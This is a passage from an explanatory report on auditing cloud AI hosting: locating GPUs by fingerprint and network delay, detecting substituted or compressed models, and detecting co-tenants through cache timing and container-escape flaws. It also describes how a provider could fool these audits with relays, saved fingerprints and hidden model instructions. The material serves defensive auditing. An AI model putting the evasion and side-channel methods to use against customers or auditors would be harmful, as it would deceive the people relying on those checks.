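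This is the best evidence so far that a tenant's software can distinguish modern data-centre GPUs of the same model. But Tee and Happel always chose the closest of 24 known chips, so if the provider substituted an unregistered chip, the program would still match it to one of the 24. An auditor needs a maximum difference beyond which the program reports no match. Fingerprints from different GPUs were generally well separated, but repeated runs on the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would cause some false alarms.

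### How a fingerprint answers a relay

Suppose the provider keeps a small server in Frankfurt and runs the model in Virginia. When an auditor measures the delay, the Frankfurt server replies in half a millisecond. The auditor's calculation correctly locates that server instead of the machine running the model.

Suppose the auditor has the fingerprint of the GPU that runs the model and asks the machine to produce it again. If the Frankfurt server runs the program on its own GPU, it returns the wrong fingerprint on time. If it forwards the request to Virginia, the correct fingerprint arrives at least 65 milliseconds late.

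The provider could also store a correct fingerprint in Frankfurt and send it whenever the auditor asks, because a chip's timing map is nearly the same every time. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map closes the gap left by relays because a different chip can't reproduce it, but that doesn't rule out a saved copy. The measuring devices also timed a reply from a network port, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay's program combines the location readings and the timing map in a certificate protected by cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal any later change. The hashes don't show that one machine produced both parts.

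Tee and Happel's seeds are meant to stop a provider from using saved answers. The auditor registers the chip with many secret seeds and uses each one only once. The provider has no saved answer for a seed it has never seen, so it has to run the program on the registered chip.

The remaining weakness is that the program takes about 2.9 seconds, while the auditor is looking for a delay of 65 milliseconds, or 2.2% of that time. If the running time varied by that much, the auditor could not distinguish a trip to Virginia from ordinary variation. A provider could also run the chip at a higher clock speed or find a more efficient version of the program. If it saved 1% of the time, or 29 milliseconds, it could move the chip about 2,900 km without the answer arriving late. A move from Frankfurt to Stockholm would require saving only 0.4%. Tee and Happel identify this danger but tested only whether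 they could recognise the chips. Neither study showed that a fingerprint could arrive punctually enough to locate a GPU.

A signature from a key inside the chip takes far less time, but an attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key, so Tee and Happel looked for an alternative.

### What the fingerprint studies leave unproven

The 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if two-run fingerprints never confused any pair, the true confusion rate could still be about 1%, treating the pairs as independent. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 H200s in a data centre would have about 100 chips that could pass for the registered one. The real rate may be far lower, but showing this will take a much larger test. More runs and more seeds would probably help.

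**Ageing and temperature.** Alpay and Alpay report a stable map over periods of up to six hours, whereas the hospital's audit covers January to June. Chips change as they age, and either kind of fingerprint might also change after a restart. The RTX 5090's median temperature was 62°C under steady load, which is little evidence of how it would behave after a cold start or in a hot summer. Tee and Happel suggest registering chips under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes.

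A provider that could simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint for a new seed could pass the test without having the chip. Tee and Happel can't rule this out, because they developed their program largely by trial and error, without understanding in detail why the fingerprints differ. They recommend repeatedly trying to break the method and keeping a stock of different fingerprinting programs, including some the provider has never seen.

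Tee and Happel plan to register chips before sale, when no suspect controls them, but a tenant can register a GPU only after renting it, on a server that the provider controls. Registering 365 seeds, enough for a daily check for a year, would take only about 2.4 hours at eight runs each. But a provider that watched the registration could record every seed and answer, and later reply from a server anywhere. For a tenant, the seeds therefore protect against a provider that becomes dishonest later or one that didn't notice the registration.

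Registration also doesn't establish where the chip was at the time. If it was already in Virginia, a year of matching fingerprints would show only that it was still the same chip. The auditor should register it when there is other evidence of its location, such as a fast reply to a nearby landmark.

A changed fingerprint often has an innocent explanation, such as a repair or a restart on a different server. For most rented machines, I would respond to a change by checking the maintenance record. A change would be more suspicious on an AWS Dedicated Host, where the customer pays to keep the same server.

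### Location checks for exported chips

Governments have a different reason to locate AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, and smugglers have moved some to China through other countries. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using network delay to locate chips. Each chip would reply to landmark servers with a message signed with its own key.

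*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on NVIDIA's H100. It estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The method can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be switched on and connected.

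They also describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already shipped to China. The case shows why regulators want more than inspections, since a replica can satisfy an inspector who reads the sticker but can't answer a signed message.

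In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional software service for monitoring data-centre GPUs, now called Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a chip's location from the delay to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as a lookup of the chip's internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software at "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits.

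Tenants can in principle use Fleet Intelligence too, since NVIDIA offers it free to "owners, operators, and cloud tenants" of its recent data-centre GPUs. But a customer has to install a program on the GPU server, which requires administrative control of the server's software. The seller might have that control on its rented machine, though not on a managed endpoint, where only the platform could install the program.

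Even a tenant that installs the program may not get independent evidence of location. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries, but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that users create these zones and assign machines to them. A new machine appears as "Unassigned". If the seller assigns a server in Virginia to a zone called Frankfurt, the inventory report could list it under Frankfurt. The guide describes no field for a location that NVIDIA has measured. An auditor who receives such a report should ask whether the location came from measurements of network delay or was entered by a user.

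The US Congress may soon require some kind of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the Commerce Secretary one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 8 December that the House's annual defence bill included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

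The mechanism needn't measure delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including location pings and periodic inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The existing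 prototype makes Foster's account plausible, though a prototype is much easier to build than a system that smugglers can't fool.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that delay measurements backed by physical inspections are the most robust feasible approach. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention. It recommends that a trusted third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. The hospital likewise has little reason to trust a measurement if the cloud provider owns both the machine and the landmark.

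The Act could cover a chip in Frankfurt if it was exported from the United States. That would help the hospital and the seller little, because the Act is meant to tell US authorities whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Moving the server from Frankfurt to Dublin could break the provider's contract with the seller without alerting those authorities.

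## Inferring the hardware and settings from a model's outputs

An auditor who can only send requests to a model, and so can't run a timing program on its chip, can still find clues to the hardware in the model's answers. Types of chip differ in how they round numbers, and a rounding difference occasionally changes a word. The answers can also show whether the platform has replaced the model with a cheaper one, but not where the model ran.

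### Why the order of rounding matters

A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, give an example that adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, whose exact sum is 101.3, and rounds to a whole number after each addition. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and adding 0.5 then gives 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101.4, which rounds to 101.

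A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and GPUs differ in how they divide that work. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe two reasons that results differ between GPUs. NVIDIA's software uses different matrix multiplication routines on different chips, and the circuits that do most of the multiplication round in undocumented ways that change between generations. They ran the same seven multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using NVIDIA's standard routines and 32-bit numbers. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs, although the differences were less than five millionths of the output's scale.

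Small numerical differences between chips change which token a model picks only when two candidates are almost equally probable. The model may then produce "Queens" on one chip and "New York" on another, and the rest of the answer can diverge because each token depends on the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Even though the models always picked the most probable token, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

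Some combinations of chip, number format and software give identical results. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues call a group of such combinations an equivalence class. An A100 and an RTX 8000 are in different classes, and so are two copies of a model on one GPU if they use different 16-bit formats, such as FP16 and the less precise BF16. But the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti are in the same class, and changing the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, did not measurably change an image model's outputs on the RTX 8000.

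Two H100s running the same software round the same way, so an auditor can learn from rounding at most which class of hardware and software produced an answer. Rounding can't identify the individual chip, though a timing fingerprint might.

### How other customers' requests change an answer

Platforms usually process several requests together in a batch because this uses a GPU more efficiently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the size of the batch can change the answer to a request, even though each answer should depend only on its own request.

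When a batch is large, each of the GPU's processors can work out a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some processors would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several of them and combines the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which can slightly change the result. A customer sees varying answers because the batch size changes with the server's load. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, a server that receives exactly the same batch twice returns exactly the same answers, so in ordinary use the variation doesn't come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

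A large Qwen model, asked 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with random word choice switched off, gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Its remedy is to add the numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the remedy and reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

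Requests in a batch normally have to be for the same model. If the seller of the record-summarising service checks its summaries with a Claude model from a shared catalogue, requests from the cloud's other customers can affect the wording of the result. If the seller hosts its own summariser on a managed endpoint, the other requests in the batch come from the seller's own customers, so an auditor can't learn anything about other tenants on the server from varying answers. In both cases, different answers to the same prompt are not evidence that the model or the chip changed.

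### Recognising a chip by its rounding

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues tried two ways to identify the hardware and software behind a model.

One method uses **border inputs**, which different setups classify differently. The auditor runs the model on two setups and alters an image in small steps until the copies disagree. In one example, a 16-bit copy labelled the image a frog and an 8-bit copy labelled it a plane. The auditor then sends the image to the platform and reads the label. This last step needs no output probabilities, but making the image requires the model's weights and access to both setups. The method worked on image models unless the chips were very similar. It was unsuitable for language models because the search uses too much GPU memory and is unstable, since the auditor can change a prompt only by whole tokens.

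The other method uses **output probabilities**, which some platforms return with each token as logarithms (log probabilities). The auditor asks the model for random words, so that many candidate tokens are about equally likely, and collects the values for the top candidates, 256 per token in some of the tests. Different setups produce values with slightly different patterns in their binary digits, and a classifier trained on known setups matches the platform's values to one of those setups.

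This method works well when the auditor has the weights and can run the model on every candidate setup. In the hardest test, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the model. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It never misclassified a BF16 setup but was right only 64% to 74% of the time with FP16, probably because BF16 rounds more coarsely and leaves a stronger pattern. In simpler tests, such as telling an A100 from an A6000, its accuracy reached 100%. Its accuracy was 99.1% on a rented cloud server running SGLang and 96.4% when distinguishing chips from Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA.

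The results are much weaker without the weights. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues report accuracy of up to three times chance, but these tests distinguished number formats rather than actual chips. They trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others. For language models, the classifier chose among four formats, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy was 60.3% on a Qwen model after training on a group that included two smaller Qwen models, but only 22.7% on Phi-3.5-mini, which had no relative in the training group.

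Because the seller owns its summariser, it could rent each kind of GPU its platform might use, run the model on all of them and train the classifier. This works only if the platform returns log probabilities, and many don't. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for up to 20 candidates per token and Google's Vertex AI for five, while Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic returned none. Platforms change these options, so the seller should check the current documentation for its kind of endpoint.

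*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that uses only prompts and answers. Its prompts provoke rounding differences at particular stages of the calculation, such as reading the prompt or reusing stored results. The tests covered four serving programs, six versions of the attention step (which relates each token to earlier ones) and three hardware devices. The method could make hardware tests possible on platforms that return only text, but three devices are far fewer than a large cloud provider uses.

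Like the program that recognised individual H200s, all these classifiers can only match an unknown chip to one they know. The auditor also has to collect reference answers at the platform's batch size, which a customer can't see. A provider can hide the pattern by randomly changing a few digits in the values it returns, with almost no overhead, or it can relay the test to a real H100.

Even an honest provider may remove the pattern by making its answers reproducible. Thinking Machines Lab's remedy would help the auditor, because it removes the variation due to load but leaves the differences between chips. Cooper and colleagues went further by fixing the order of additions on every chip and using only arithmetic that the chips perform identically. The matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work then gave bit-for-bit identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. If providers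 adopted this method for the whole model, an auditor with the weights could check an answer exactly on any of these three chips, but could no longer tell which one had produced it.

### What earlier tests for a substituted model could detect

A provider can save money by running a smaller model than the customer requested or by compressing the requested one. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 (FP8 or INT8) instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, and its answers change only slightly.

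Cai and colleagues tried the available tests against a provider that wants to avoid detection and found none that was reliable.

**Recognising a model's style.** Earlier researchers trained classifiers that told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish a model from its compressed copy, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

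When asked about themselves, models can often name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction for the model to give a different name.

**Comparing benchmark scores.** On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. An auditor would need many runs to confirm such a small difference.

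An auditor can collect many answers to the same prompts from the platform and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. This test had some success detecting compression of a large model when the provider used the compressed version for every request. When the provider used it for only 20% of requests, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

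Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and compared several companies' answers to 100 prompts with answers from copies of two models they ran themselves. No answer matched exactly. Rounding and differences in serving software could explain this, so a mismatch is not evidence that a company substituted a different model.

Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, because changing the weights changes almost all of them. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison and must allow for the small shifts that hardware, software and batching cause. The provider can defeat the test by withholding the log probabilities, or by returning genuine ones only when it recognises an audit.

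An auditor without a trusted copy of the model can still watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with a single prompt and the log probabilities of a single output token, which makes frequent checks cheap. The method flags new GPUs as well as new weights, so an alarm is a reason to ask the platform what changed. It detects only changes, so it would miss a compressed copy that the platform was already running when the checks began.

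### Three methods from 2026

Three newer methods deal with some of these weaknesses. Two of them need the provider's cooperation.

**IMMACULATE** makes the provider prove how it produced a sample of its answers. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe four steps:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic hash of the model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.
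2. For every request, it records the scores from which the model chose each token and sends the customer a hash of them with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answers.
4. The provider reruns each audited request at full precision, forcing the same choice of tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores were from the full-precision ones.

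The third step keeps the provider from treating audited requests specially. The fourth forces the same tokens, so that a tiny rounding difference early in an answer doesn't change everything after it. Guo and colleagues measure the distance at each token as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. With Llama 3 70B, this distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in an honest 16-bit run, 1.7% with 8-bit compression, and 11% when they substituted the 8B model.

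The method detected compression in only 1.3% to 10.3% of compressed requests, so it needs to audit many requests. If it audits 3,000 a day and raises an alarm only when at least four look wrong, a provider that compresses the model for 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of triggering the alarm each day, and would almost certainly trigger it within a month. At the same detection rate, a provider that compresses the model for 1% of requests would trigger it on roughly one day in 4,000.

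Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 would look wrong, but they extrapolated this figure from tests on only thousands of requests. Recording the scores reduces a server's output by no more than about 1%, but a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. A service with billions of requests could handle the extra work, but the hospital's seller, which checked 40,000 summaries in March, would send more than twice as many audit requests as real ones. The method also doesn't avoid trusted hardware entirely, because the prototype ran its proofs in a protected area of an Intel processor.

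**API-TAIL** needs no cooperation from the provider, but the auditor must have the model's weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. The auditor collects 200 answers and uses its own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each one is. If the model gives the token at position $t$ a probability $p_t$, the surprise is $s_t = -\log p_t$. The average surprise that the model itself expects at that point is $H_t$, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score for an answer is

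$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

An answer from the claimed model should usually score near zero, while one from another model tends to contain tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability. The auditor doesn't know the temperature the provider used, so the program finds the temperature at which the 200 scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit, which is between five and eight depending on the model and the type of request. Mei and colleagues set these limits by running the genuine models under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

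Mei and colleagues simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. In 13 of 16 cases, their method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. It was weakest against the closest substitute, the previous version of the same model. It detected that version 33% to 42% of the time on short answers and almost never on long answers from the developer's own platform. They also adjusted the older statistical test that Cai and colleagues had examined, so that it tolerated the same legitimate settings. In the comparable experiments, the adjusted test detected none of the 10% substitutions.

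Ordinary honest hosts each triggered false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a seller could easily run it every month. But if monthly audits were independent, an honest host with a 6.9% false alarm rate would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The seller should repeat a failed audit with more requests before accusing anyone.

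*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes **SUMMARK**, which puts a secret pattern in the short summaries of reasoning that some models show beside their answers. Before deployment, the auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often. Later, the auditor counts those tokens in a published summary. If the summary came from another model, the count will probably be too low.

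With the limit set to allow 1% false alarms, the method caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main tests used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and half the summaries came from a substitute. Fraud may be much rarer, and if a provider substituted only 1% of summaries, about half of the flagged summaries would be false alarms.

The method's larger weakness is that it checks the summary of the reasoning, not the answer. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and the summary with the genuine one. It could also imitate the pattern of genuine summaries. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a substitute model on genuine summaries, the auditor accepted up to 62.9% of the forgeries.

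| | IMMACULATE | API-TAIL | SUMMARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor needs | A provider that commits to the weights, records scores and supplies proofs | The text of the answers and a copy of the weights | A provider that enrols its models in advance and uses the add-on |
| Share of answers altered | At least 10%, by assumption | 10% in the main tests | 50% in the main tests |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, extrapolated | At most 6.9% of audits of ordinary honest hosts | 1% of summaries, by design |
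| Cost | Up to about 1% of output, plus slow proofs | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes per audit | Training one add-on per model, on up to 5,000 examples |
| 8-bit compression | Counts as fraud; each request is weak evidence | Counts as legitimate | Usually detected, but rarely in some tests of the smallest model |

API-TAIL suits the seller best, because the seller has the weights and a managed endpoint returns the text. The method uses ordinary prompts and one answer to each, so the seller may not need test requests and could instead score a random sample of answers its customers have already received. Because the sample is chosen afterwards, the platform can't treat those requests differently. The seller would need the hospital's permission to use patients' records this way, and would have to set a new alarm limit for its own model and kind of text.

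### When honest settings look like fraud

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model, and some of these changes are hard to distinguish from substitution.

Cai and colleagues point out that if a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a poor benchmark score could be due to either a high temperature or a cheaper model. Many hosts also apply penalties that discourage repetition, including the official service for one of the two models that Mei and colleagues tested. When they left penalties out of the settings they treated as legitimate, their test flagged that service in up to 26.9% of audits. Another host openly documents that it adds its own instructions to every request. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nothing suggested that it was using the wrong model.

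The date can also change a model's answers. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. Cooper and colleagues found that if a comparison of GPUs ran past midnight, this alone changed the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts. An auditor who tested one platform on Monday and another on Tuesday could easily attribute these differences to the hardware.

Compression is harder to classify because researchers disagree about whether it is fraud. Guo and colleagues treat an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model as cheating. Mei and colleagues accept it, since many hosts openly advertise 8-bit weights, and three hosts that used 4-bit weights for a Qwen model passed almost every audit. Either view can be right, depending on what the provider promised, so a contract that gives only the model's name leaves the question open.

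A fault can also look like substitution. The compiler error that affected Claude in 2025 sometimes dropped the most probable token, and an auditor's copy of the model would have assigned very low probabilities to some of the resulting answers.

The seller can prevent much of this confusion by getting the platform to state in writing the model's version, number format, temperature, penalties and any added instructions. The seller should then run its own copy with those settings and the same date before setting the limit for an alarm. If an audit finds 15 surprising answers where the limit is seven, the seller should first check whether they have something in common, such as a language, an unusual length or the hour at which the platform produced them. If they all came from one afternoon, a faulty update is more likely than a provider quietly substituting a cheaper model all month.

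## Finding out whether other customers share the machine

The hospital also asked which other customers use the machines that summarise its patients' records. No test will reveal their names, but one can sometimes show that another customer is on the same server. A different kind of test can show whether one customer's requests leave traces that another can detect, which matters more for patients' records than whether the server is shared.

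### Four levels of sharing

Almost every customer of a public cloud shares a building with others. When customers share a server, their virtual machines, each with its own operating system, use the same processors, memory and network card. Servers built for AI often hold eight GPUs, so eight customers can each have a GPU to themselves and still share the rest of the server.

Platforms can divide a single **accelerator** in two ways. Customers' programs can take turns on it, as in Alibaba Cloud's trial system, or the chip can be split into partitions. Many of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can be split into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors and part of the memory. Partitions interfere with each other less than programs that take turns, but they still share the chip's power supply and its connection to the server.

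Customers share a machine most closely when one running copy of a model answers requests from many of them, often in the same batch. They then share the weights, the serving program and sometimes a cache of recent prompts.

| Hosting arrangement | What customers usually share | What the platform tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machine | The building and, unless the customer pays for a dedicated one, the server | Whether the server is dedicated, but nothing about the neighbours |
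| Managed endpoint for the owner's model | The building, the server and often the GPU at different times of day; the running copy serves only the owner's customers | Usually nothing |
| Model from a platform's catalogue | Everything, including the running copy | At most, which accounts share a cache |

Large clouds usually rent out whole GPUs, but some AI hosting services run applications from different customers on one GPU. SecurityWeek names Hugging Face and SAP AI Core as examples. On a managed endpoint, whether customers share a GPU can also change within minutes, because the platform may lend out an idle one.

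### How a neighbour shows up in timing

Programs on the same server slow each other down slightly by competing for its hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which is much faster than the main memory. A customer can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait a moment and read the data back. If the reads are slow, another program has used that part of the cache and pushed the customer's data out. Main memory, disks and network links also slow down when two customers use them heavily at once.

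In 2009, customers of AWS's EC2 service hardly needed such methods. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) found in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that each server had its own visible network address, so two virtual machines behind the same address were neighbours. They identified 31 such pairs and checked them by sending a five-bit message through the shared hard disk. One machine either read from the disk or left it idle, and the other timed its own reads. The message arrived intact in 60 of 62 attempts and with a single wrong bit in the other two. Neighbours also had shorter network delays, with a median round trip of 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 0.44 to 0.55 to other machines in the same zone and more than 1 to machines in other zones.

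Ristenpart and colleagues also showed that a stranger could often get onto the same machine as a customer of their choice. They proposed letting customers pay for servers that nobody else could use. Amazon soon offered them, but a customer who paid for one had no way to check that nobody else was using it. NASA and Amazon had already spent seven months negotiating a contract because they disagreed about NASA's right to inspect the hardware.

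*HomeAlone* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2011) describes a detector that customers of dedicated servers can use to check whether anyone else is on the machine. All the customer's virtual machines on the server stop using a randomly chosen sixteenth of the cache. One of them then fills that part with data, waits 30 milliseconds and times how long the data takes to read back. After 25 such trials, spaced a few seconds apart, a classifier tests whether the remaining cache activity is more than the provider's own software would cause.

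On a test server with four of the customer's machines, the detector found a busy neighbour 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the program the neighbour was running. It raised false alarms about 1% of the time and slowed the customer's own programs by less than 5%. Ten runs together, if independent, would catch even the hardest-to-detect neighbour more than 99.8% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

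An idle neighbour was much harder to find. The test detected an idle Windows machine about 70% of the time, but a Linux machine with no active applications only about 15% of the time. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an idle Linux neighbour, one test that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 46%. For the busy neighbour that was hardest to detect, the same result would lower the chance from 50% to 14%.

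In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested AWS, Google and Microsoft and found that most of the earlier checks no longer worked. Private networks now hid the internal addresses, and round-trip times no longer showed whether two customers shared a machine. Cache tests had become unreliable because many servers had two or more processors, each with its own cache, so a customer could miss a neighbour on a different processor.

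Processors in the same server still shared the path to main memory, however. Varadarajan and colleagues had one virtual machine heavily load that path while another timed its own memory reads. On their test servers, the reads took about 3.5 times as long when the two virtual machines shared a server, even on separate processors. A doubling was enough to identify virtual machines sharing a server at AWS and Google. At Microsoft they used a threshold of a 50% increase, and the result was very sensitive to the choice of threshold on one type of AMD processor.

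This test needs two cooperating virtual machines, so it doesn't detect other customers who aren't taking part. It can check what a provider reports about a customer's own virtual machines. If AWS gives two of the seller's virtual machines the same host identifier, they should slow each other down during the test. If they don't, the seller can ask AWS to explain the discrepancy. The 2015 figures may no longer hold, because newer Intel processors can detect the unusual memory operations the test uses and let the system software block them.

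Sharing a machine with other customers remains a concern on newer services such as serverless platforms, which start small programs on demand. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) showed that programs from different accounts can still be brought together on one server on these platforms.

None of these experiments used GPUs. A timing map of the GPU wouldn't help detect other customers, since other work on the chip barely changes the map. A simpler check is to fill the GPU's memory. If the provider says it is renting out a whole 80 GB GPU but the tenant can store only 35 GB on it, either another program is using the rest or the tenant has been given a partition. Even a tenant that can fill all 80 GB may be sharing the GPU, because the platform could be moving customers' data in and out between turns.

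### Why the neighbour has no name, and silence proves little

A slow read shows that something used the cache, but not which account was responsible. The activity of a bank, a games company and the provider's own maintenance program can look much the same. AWS's scrambled network identifiers don't help identify the account either.

At best, researchers have been able to confirm a guess about who a neighbour is. Varadarajan and colleagues set up their own website on AWS and put pressure on the memory of a server that ran part of it. The average request time rose from 4.7 to 10.6 milliseconds. The slowdown shrank as they spread the site over more servers, and with nine it was too small to use. An auditor shouldn't try this on anyone else's website, because it works by slowing the site down. The auditor would also have to repeat the test for every company that might share the machine. The provider's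 assignment records would show who shares it, but handing them over would reveal one customer's affairs to another.

A test may find no sign of a neighbour for several reasons besides an empty server. The neighbour may be idle, use another processor, or arrive shortly after the test. The provider may also have divided the cache so that customers can't disturb each other. That isolation is good for the hospital, but the hospital still doesn't know whether it shares the server.

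A positive result is more useful, at least on a server that the provider has promised to one customer. Zhang, Juels and colleagues expected their detector to catch mostly configuration errors and cost-cutting. They assumed the provider wasn't trying to defeat the test, which is reasonable for those cases. A provider that wanted the customer's data wouldn't need to put another tenant on the server, because it already controls the software that the customer's system runs on.

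### When the barrier between customers fails

Sharing a server does no harm as long as the barrier between customers holds. Many AI hosting services separate customers with containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the core of the operating system with the other containers on the server. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is usually harder to break out of.

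In January 2024 the security company Wiz reported a serious weakness to Replicate, a platform that runs customers' models. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, an attacker could have read all customers' prompts and results and altered the answers. Replicate fixed the problem promptly, and no customer data was compromised. The weak point was a central queue that held many customers' requests. A customer with its own GPU would presumably have been just as exposed, because its prompts went through the same queue.

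*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz's researchers later reached Replicate's queue again, this time through a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw allowed a malicious container to reach the files of the server it was running on. At the cloud company DigitalOcean, it opened a way to customers' models, source code and passwords. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2, and the researchers worked with Replicate and DigitalOcean on repairs to their platforms.

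In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a second flaw in the toolkit, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have taken full control of a server and stolen or changed the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz said containers "are not a strong security barrier" and advised platforms not to rely on them alone.

No timing test would have warned a customer about any of this. The hospital's auditor should instead ask the seller three things: whether the platform separates customers with virtual machines or only with containers, which version of the toolkit it runs, and how long it took to install the 2025 fix. A seller that rents its own machine can look up the version if it installed the toolkit itself. A seller that uses a managed endpoint has to get the answer from the platform or from an audit report that tests how quickly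 the platform installs security updates. Encrypting a virtual machine's memory adds another barrier, but it wouldn't protect prompts waiting unencrypted in a central queue.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

Customers who share a running model can leak information to each other even if nobody breaks through a barrier. A model must process the whole prompt before it produces the first token. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so serving programs save the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a test with a small Qwen model on an A100 in which a saved prompt took about a fifth as long as a new one.

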